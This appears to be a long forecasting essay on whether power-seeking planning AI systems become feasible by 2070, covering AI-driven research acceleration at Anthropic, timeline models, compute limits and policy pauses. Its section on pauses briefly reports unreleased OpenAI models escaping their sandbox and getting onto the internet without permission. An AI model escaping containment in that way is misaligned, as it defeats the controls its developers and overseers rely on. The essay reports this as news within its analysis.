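growth rate of S = k × L^a × C^(1 − a) / S^b

Here S is the efficiency of the software, L is research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters compared with computing power. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

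While people do all the research, L and C come from outside the loop, and a company has to keep hiring people and buying chips just to hold the growth rate steady. Once AI does the research, L rises with S. If L is proportional to S^m and the company buys no more chips, the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(am − b)

Growth speeds up if the product am is greater than b and fades if it is smaller. The value of m should be at least about one, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. It is higher if those researchers are also more capable.

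For illustration, let a be 0.5 and m be 2, and suppose that the first doubling of S takes a year:

| b | am − b | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Takes 29% less time | 3.3 years |
| 1.0 | 0 | Takes the same time | 10 years |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Takes 41% more time | 75 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes three years or most of a century, depending on b, which nobody has measured well. In the top row, efficiency becomes infinite after about three and a half years, just as Roodman's growth curve becomes infinite at a finite date, so the equation must stop holding before then.

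Progress can also speed up without the loop sustaining itself. If AI suddenly took over all research, L and the growth rate would both jump, even if b were high enough to slow growth again afterwards. Tom Davidson, who made the base-rate estimates, thinks full automation would make progress two to three times faster even if no further acceleration followed.

### Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model

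In 2023, Davidson extended Cotra's biological anchors model to include AI speeding up AI research. The main inputs are the computation needed to train an AI that could do every cognitive task, how much less is needed for an AI that could do a fifth of them, and how much research it takes to improve chips and algorithms. As AI automates more tasks, the model adds AI labour to that research. Its outputs include the date of full automation and the time between automating a fifth of tasks and automating all of them. When Crox updated the inputs, the model gave 2030 for AGI.

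The AI Futures Model comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of Carlsmith's reviewers. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a story about the near future with numerical forecasts in its appendices, which Lifland discusses in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The model has three main milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
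- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human research team without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task.

The model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. It then estimates how quickly AI acquires "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results) and how fast progress becomes once AI does most of the research. The forecasters enter their own probability distributions for the uncertain parameters, and the model returns a distribution of dates for each milestone.

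A SAR would very probably be an APS system. It would do almost all of AI research better than the best people, which surely counts as a task that brings power, and it couldn't run a research programme without planning. Strategic awareness is less certain, but a system that knew so much about AI companies would almost certainly understand what more computing power would do for its projects. A forecaster's probability of SAR by 2070 is therefore roughly a lower bound on their probability that the feasibility premise is true.

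### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training computation, algorithms and staffing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

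The main public evidence is that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The estimate includes three unreleased models. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and Infobae attributes the difference to the newer models.

The confidence interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

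METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though there are signs that these will soon matter more.

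Nobody outside the two organisations can check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that its researchers are unsure how to fit the evidence together. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason for the redactions. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

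METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computation for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The finding also covers only a very small part of the time left before 2070.

The highest productivity estimates come from informal polls of Anthropic's staff in October, in which users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys and recommended larger samples, different framing and more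 detailed answer options.

The benchmark index may overstate progress on ordinary research because its tasks are easy to check, but METR also has evidence that the index has sometimes risen less than AI's real-world effects have.

### What Anthropic has concluded

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met if models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the old rate, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change. In August Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was below a factor of two, and it was fairly confident that causes other than AI explained the 2025 speed-up.

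In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with part of this and thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still lean towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by that date, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

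On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The statements are compatible, but the later one is a forecast. As Zinner points out, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

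McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and on 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him and is sceptical of such warnings from a company that had just listed its shares. A company selling shares benefits from seeming close to a breakthrough, but it also faces legal risk if its prospectus is false. The announcement of 10 November is therefore somewhat more credible than an ordinary claim by an AI company.

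### How much help doubling progress takes

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have increased research labour by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate the increase in labour. She works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence.

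If training computation grows no faster than before, the whole speed-up in effective compute has to come from better algorithms, so algorithms must improve more than twice as fast as before. With Crox's growth rates of 3.6 times a year for computation and 3 times a year for algorithms, they would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

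Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so a is 0.5 in the equation above. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast, without more computing power for experiments, then takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing, and she estimates that it is perhaps ten times as much by now.

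This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but I would put little weight on the match.

Cotra's figure depends heavily on a, the exponent on labour. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must rise about fourfold when a is 0.7 and about 21-fold when a is 0.3, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The polls are too weak to show which value is right.

Individual productivity is also different from a company's progress. Suppose an engineer spends half their time coding and half deciding what to build and checking the results. If each piece of code needs its share of that other work, even instant coding can only double the engineer's output, as a comment under a post by METR's Thomas Kwa explains. A company can lose more of the gain if its researchers test ideas faster but then wait for chips to run the experiments. A twelvefold gain in personal productivity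 could therefore come with a doubling of overall progress, or much less.

### The forecasts of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published a revised forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of a 0.9 increase is about 0.7.

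The result surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%. He had given a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters in the group think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

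They reached these dates by several routes:

| What they extrapolated | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| How much more productive staff say AI makes them, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much each extra ECI point adds to research productivity, if the staff's reports are accurate | December 2027 |
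| The same, if AI contributed almost nothing until a year ago | July 2027 |
| A simple model of Davidson's that assumes the loop can sustain itself without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In the last row, the forecasters left the model unchanged but kept only the runs that matched the speed-up they infer from METR's study. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste includes no further acceleration, so the forecast for 2027 doesn't depend entirely on the loop getting stronger.

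The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use roughly the same year of data from one company, Anthropic. Two of the rows directly use reports from its staff, and another is based on its own ratings of how much research it has automated. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 was unusually fast, most of the estimates will be too early.

Filtering the model is also less reliable if very few runs matched the new evidence, because the remaining runs are unusual and several of their parameters may have extreme values. Those runs are a good guide only if the model is right about how research works, and such an inaccurate forecast is a reason to doubt that it is. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the forecast was wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They also wrote the post quickly and say it may contain errors, though they think these are very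 unlikely to change the main result.

The speed-up might also be smaller than 1.7. METR wouldn't be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of its range. If 80% of that increase is due to AI, then AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 speed-up that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz.

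The 2027 date can affect a forecast for 2070 even if the forecaster doubts it. Someone who thinks the date has a 30% chance of being right, and that APS systems have a 60% chance of being feasible by 2070 if the date is wrong, should put 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72% on the feasibility premise.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

METR's study is better evidence that AI is speeding up research now than that the acceleration will continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

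He divides the loop into parts that roughly match the exponents in the equation. More capable AI supplies more research labour (m), and he now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to. The extra labour has to increase total research effort while computing power stays fixed (a), and he is slightly more confident than before that it can. That effort then has to produce more capable AI despite the shortage of easy ideas (b), and his view has changed only a little here too. He thinks the question could still go either way and says he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

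Earlier evidence mostly pointed to a weak feedback loop between AI and AI research. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI probably hadn't made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to explain the company's faster progress. One explanation Todd found more plausible was that Anthropic had built a much larger model earlier than the trend would suggest, which it couldn't keep doing at the same rate. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in April to reasoning models. METR's own team hadn't expected AI to speed up research this much, because of diminishing returns and the field's dependence on growing computation.

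These findings concerned earlier systems, so AI may speed up AI research more now than it did then. METR's researchers changed their minds after seeing private data, which is some evidence that it does. But the earlier cases also show that progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research.

Davidson has a good reply to people who doubt AI's role in the acceleration. If progress really has sped up without more labour from AI, the existing research effort must have become more productive, which also strengthens the feedback loop. The reply doesn't work if the acceleration is partly an illusion, because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow or the index overstates its recent progress. It is also weaker if the gain in productivity was temporary, as it would be if reinforcement learning had only opened up a new supply of easy ideas.

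Computing power is the most plausible bottleneck. Some economists think labour and computing power must grow together, so extra labour achieves almost nothing by itself. If METR is right about what caused the doubling, that view is wrong for now, but computing power could still become a bottleneck later. An AI that designs experiments a hundred times faster than a person would barely speed up experiments if the chips were already busy. In the equation, a would fall as labour became plentiful. In the top row of the earlier table, if a fell from 0.5 to 0.2, am would fall from 1 to 0.4, which is below b, and the loop would start to fade.

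Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs. If so, researchers can't discover them through small experiments, however much labour AI provides. Davidson takes this possibility seriously, but METR found no bottlenecks for the coming year, which counts against it.

The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real research work is another reason for doubt. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* confirms the gap exists. It estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while the horizon on typical internal work is only a half to a third as long as on METR's. The horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the tasks AI is best at than on the tasks a company mostly needs done. But the gap between METR's tasks and internal work doesn't seem to be growing rapidly,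 whereas Naam thinks it is growing. He also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI, so his argument doesn't directly refute METR's findings on Anthropic.

The strength of the loop matters most to the feasibility premise if growth in computing power slows before anyone can build an APS system. A self-sustaining loop could continue without more chips. Under the bottom row of the earlier table, software would become only about 350 times as efficient between 2027 and 2070. Effective compute grows by that much in two and a half years at the rates Crox estimated.

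## What could delay arrival past 2070

The feasibility premise will be false only if APS systems remain impossible or unaffordable to build for another 44 years. Carlsmith thinks people will probably be able to build agents that rival humans at some point, "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". His 35% probability that the premise is false has to cover such disruptions, as well as the chance that AI developers run out of resources or that their present methods never produce APS systems.

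### Chips, power, data and money

According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), developers will probably be able to carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. Electricity is likely to run short first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

According to estimates in The Decoder, a single site could supply a training run with 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a network of distant sites could supply 2 to 45 gigawatts. The largest runs may need more than one site can provide. Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, forecast that these runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to Longterm Wiki. For comparison, all AI data centres in the United States had a total capacity of about 5 gigawatts when the forecast was made, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI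 training*.

Chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory and the equipment that packages it with processors. Training data may also become scarce, and very large training runs lose time passing data between chips.

Funding is another limit. If the trends of early 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would contain 2 million chips and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP, which is about $300 billion for the United States today. A run costs much less than the supercomputer because it uses only part of the machine's working life. Even so, spending clearly can't keep multiplying for long after 2030.

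Growth could also stop sooner. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might. So far, growth has continued. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (November 2026). ETV Bharat reported that METR saw no convincing sign that Anthropic would hit a bottleneck within the next 12 months.

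Suppose the largest training run reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 and no later run costs more. If the price of computation keeps halving every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, it will halve 16 times by 2070, so the same money will buy about 65,000 times as much computation. The table also accounts for algorithms improving at Cotra's rate (1.3 times a year) or Crox's (3 times a year), and gives the result as the equivalent FLOP using 2020 algorithms.

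| Yearly improvement in algorithms, 2020–2030 | Yearly improvement after 2030 | 2030 | 2050 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | None | 3 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^35 |
| 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 3 × 10^30 | 1 × 10^35 | 7 × 10^39 |
| 3 times | None | 1 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^36 | 8 × 10^38 |
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 1 × 10^34 | 6 × 10^38 | 3 × 10^43 |

Even in the top row, effective compute passes the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor (3 × 10^34) in the 2060s. She gives 65% of her weight to that anchor and the less demanding ones. In the third row, effective compute also passes the median of the long-horizon anchor.

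Progress would feel very slow, though. On Crox's figures, effective compute now grows almost 11-fold a year, while cheaper hardware alone would increase it only about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the forty years after 2030 would bring less progress than five years do now.

The table may also overstate future compute. Chipmakers pay for better chips out of growing sales, and researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so both kinds of progress could slow if spending stops growing. If the price of computation halved only every five years after 2030 and algorithms stopped improving, the top row would reach 7 × 10^32 FLOP in 2070. That is enough to meet the medians of only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together carry 25% of the weight. But with the faster algorithms before 2030, effective compute would still reach 3 × 10^36 FLOP despite this slowdown, well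 past the medium-horizon median.

A forecaster who expects a long slump still needs a reason to think that the requirement is very high or that algorithms have improved much more slowly than Crox estimates. METR's time horizons make this harder to argue, because even on the slower trend they reach a work-year in mid-2030, about when the slump would begin.

### Are present methods missing something?

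More computation helps only if the methods can make use of it. Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a good model of the physical world. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of their actions, and choose actions by comparing those predictions. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus argued that neural networks cope badly with cases unlike their training data, and that reliable systems will also need explicit symbols, stored knowledge and reasoning.

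The grasp of physics that LeCun says is missing matters most for robots and cars. A system can look for software flaws, prove theorems or write propaganda without handling objects, so it might qualify as an APS system without understanding physics well. Marcus' objection that systems fail unpredictably in unfamiliar situations is more serious for the feasibility premise. Opponents in business or war will look for those situations, and a system that fails unpredictably can't fully automate a task.

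Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, suggest that another obstacle is how slowly AI learns when practice is slow or expensive. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, could play 44 million games in nine hours because a computer could play and score each game quickly and cheaply. Waymo's self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, and after 14 years they still hadn't reached human level. If this is the main obstacle, AI should improve quickly wherever a program can check the results, and slowly elsewhere.

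Recent results fit that pattern. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. The model proposed a circuit, got a score from an automatic evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of its circuits were at least ten times better than published ones. On 30 November, Anthropic added that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underpins two major security standards.

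The second result is closer to Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power. Breaking a rival's encryption, for example, brings a lot of power, and a computer can check whether the method works. Slow practice is therefore a smaller obstacle to APS systems than to machines that do every job. It is still a large obstacle in military strategy, because nobody can fight a war millions of times to learn from it. An APS system also doesn't need to keep learning after training.

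These results don't rebut Marcus' view, because when an evaluator throws out every bad circuit, even an unreliable model can succeed with one good attempt. Naam's finding that reliability grows slowly in real research work is better evidence for Marcus' view.

But a critic of present methods can still expect APS systems by 2070. LeCun is working on an alternative himself, and the 44 years before 2026 were long enough for researchers to popularise backpropagation (the standard way to train neural networks), train deep networks on graphics chips and invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. To put invented numbers on this, suppose there is a 40% chance that present methods are enough. If they aren't, suppose one new idea is needed and has a 2% chance of turning up each year. The chance that someone finds it by 2070 is 1 − 0.98^44, or 59%, so the chance of APS systems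 is:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.59 = 0.75

If two such ideas are needed and researchers can find the second only after the first, the chance of having both by 2070 is 22%, and the total drops to 53%. A forecaster who doubts present methods therefore has to say how many ideas are missing and how hard they are to find.

### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for an Open Philanthropy contest on the probability of AGI by 2043. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean that such systems must be deployed at scale by 2043. They list ten conditions, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones hold, and repeat the exercise for 2100.

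| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 | Does the feasibility premise need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% | Yes, but for fewer tasks |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | Not an issue | For some tasks |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 75% | No |
| Good, cheap robots | 60% | 90% | No |
| Mass production of chips and power | 46% | 99% | No |
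| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 90% | Only if regulation stops research |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% | Only if the delay stops research |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% | 98% | Yes |

The probabilities of the ten steps multiply to 0.4% for 2043 and 41% for 2100. Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps almost always gives a small result, as the essay acknowledges, but the steps themselves matter more here.

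Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for running cost, robots and mass production multiply to just 4.4% by 2043, so these three conditions account for most of their pessimism. All three concern replacing human workers across the economy, but a government could run an APS system in one data centre, with no robots, at $10,000 an hour. The paper's list of achievements that would *not* count as transformative AGI includes something close to an APS system. It is a machine as intelligent as people that advises governments and writes well-cited scientific papers but needs enormous computing resources.

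If we keep only the conditions on algorithms, learning, war, pandemics and depression, the same numbers give 14% by 2043 and 71% by 2100. Interpolating linearly gives about 41% by 2070. This figure is rough because the probabilities we kept assume that the conditions we dropped are also met. It is probably too low for APS systems, which need to excel at only some tasks. So someone could accept nearly every number in the essay and still think the feasibility premise is more likely true than false.

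One part of the argument about running costs, its estimate of the brain's computation, does threaten feasibility. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. In her formula, a higher brain estimate means that the model needs more computation for each data point and also more data, so her medium-horizon requirement would rise about a billionfold, to 3 × 10^43 FLOP. Effective compute reaches that level around 2070 only in the last row of the earlier table.

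However, AI systems already do some of the work of leading mathematicians with far less computation than the essay claims the brain performs. Even if the essay is right about the brain, a machine doesn't seem to need that much computation to beat people at something important.

### Pauses, bans and disasters

A ban on building APS systems wouldn't make the feasibility premise false if the knowledge and money to build them existed, but a halt to research could keep people from gaining that knowledge. In practice, a ban on large training runs would also hold back research, because developers learn a great deal from training each new model.

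AI companies tried several kinds of restraint in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its most capable models after another model got onto the internet without permission. OpenAI said this came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), and by 30 November it was referring to the pause in the past tense.

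Between those two pauses, the companies also began to call for a slower pace in general. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed one on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive had argued that capabilities should improve slowly enough for work on their risks to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). But Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of a coordinated slowdown.

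Anthropic's chief executive announced the latest steps on 30 November in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic is delaying the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Business Standard, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research on more capable successors. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the six-week delay, but the company may extend that delay in January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

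Delays of a few weeks make no difference to a forecast for 2070. The proposals for new laws could matter more, although as of early December they were still only proposals:

| Who proposes it | What it would do | Could it make the premise false? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive | Make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors, and let regulators block unsafe training | Only if regulators blocked training for decades |
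| OpenAI | Limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and loosen the limit as safety improves | Probably not |
| Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | Outlaw superintelligent AI permanently | Only if it also stopped research on weaker systems |
| Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project | Pause AI research and development, then negotiate an international slowdown | Yes, if it lasted long enough |

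According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the Anthropic proposal would limit capabilities rather than computing power but does not yet specify the limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's plan does not specify who would enforce its limits. The plan also targets systems far beyond human understanding, so developers could meet the APS standard without reaching those limits.

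Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) makes the strongest proposal for restraint. It argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

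The amount of restraint needed to delay APS systems past 2070 depends on when they would otherwise arrive. If they would become feasible in 2032 at the present pace of research, every country capable of that research would have to slow it about ninefold from 2027. If they would otherwise arrive in 2050, halving the pace would be enough. Restraint is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt arrival by 2070 for someone who already expects slow progress.

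War could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 in a world on track for transformative AGI, mainly because China might invade Taiwan, which made 92% of the most advanced chips in 2019. They think such a war would have a 75% chance of delaying transformative AGI past 2042, so the overall risk of delay from war is 30%. But they expect chip production to move elsewhere within years, so this risk falls to 10% for 2100. Including pandemics and depressions raises the 2100 risk to 16%.

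A disaster could keep APS systems infeasible until 2070 only if it stopped research or advanced chipmaking for decades, as a large nuclear war might. The knowledge could survive such a disaster, but the premise would still be false if nobody could afford to build an APS system. The disaster would also have to come before APS systems became feasible. If they become feasible in 2035, a war in 2050 could destroy every one of them, but the premise would already have come true.

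## How earlier forecasts have fared, and how to combine methods

The methods covered so far give probabilities for 2070 that range from about 10% to nearly 100%, so a forecaster has to decide how much to trust each one. The record of earlier forecasts can help. People have published predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and researchers have scored 25-year forecasts about world politics.

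### Dates for AI since 1950

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone had given a range, and separated the 62 by experts from the 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs.

Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped people predict when AI would arrive. Among the experts, 34% expected it in 16 to 25 years, compared with 39% of non-experts. Experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years, and their predictions followed much the same pattern as everyone else's. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 also followed this pattern. Armstrong and Sotala think expertise didn't help mainly because people who predict AI almost never get feedback.

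They also tested the popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which revisits the same data, reports almost no correlation between a person's age and how long they expected AI to take.

The database consists of public statements, and AI Impacts found that these give earlier dates than similar people give in surveys. People who expect AI soon may have more reason to announce it. The old habit of placing AI about twenty years away is stronger evidence that forecasters reasoned poorly than that their dates were wrong. A 2012 prediction that AI would take 16 to 25 years pointed to 2028–2037, which is close to what many trend models now give.

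Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later examined five famous predictions, including the one behind the Dartmouth workshop, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. That is a point in favour of explicit models like Cotra's. But people still have to choose the inputs, and one bad input put her dates decades later than the corrected model's.

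### Experts' forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). The forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether various borders would change.

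The score for each forecast is the Brier score:

(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. These are the averages over all three periods:

| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists still scored about 0.05 on their 25-year forecasts. Someone who had ruled out any change would have scored 0.12, because 5 of the 42 cases did change. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, and everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast as for nuclear weapons.

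One possible explanation is that people understand how to build a bomb much better than they understand why countries break up. AI forecasting resembles both problems. Specialists can measure how fast computing power grows and estimate when it will reach a given level, but their knowledge helps much less in judging which level is enough for an APS system, because nobody has ever seen one developed.

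This is weak evidence for any claim about 2070. The samples were small, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose variables that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that this biased the test.

The study also revealed a common mistake in thinking about long periods. If an event has the same probability f in every period, its probability over T periods is:

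1 − (1 − f)^T

At a constant rate, a 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25 years and about 60% over the 44 years to 2070. But most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave lower chances for the later dates than a constant rate implies, probably because they stayed too close to their first answer. Someone who puts 10% on APS systems by 2031 and only 20% by 2070 may be making the same mistake. They could also have a good reason, such as expecting the boom in AI spending to end, but they should be able to state it.

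### Forecasts of the last few years

FRI's 2022 tournament covered climate, nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI, so it can show whether forecasters underestimate all technology or only AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them were about AI, and the table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

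| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So forecasters don't generally underestimate technology. The average participant also did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

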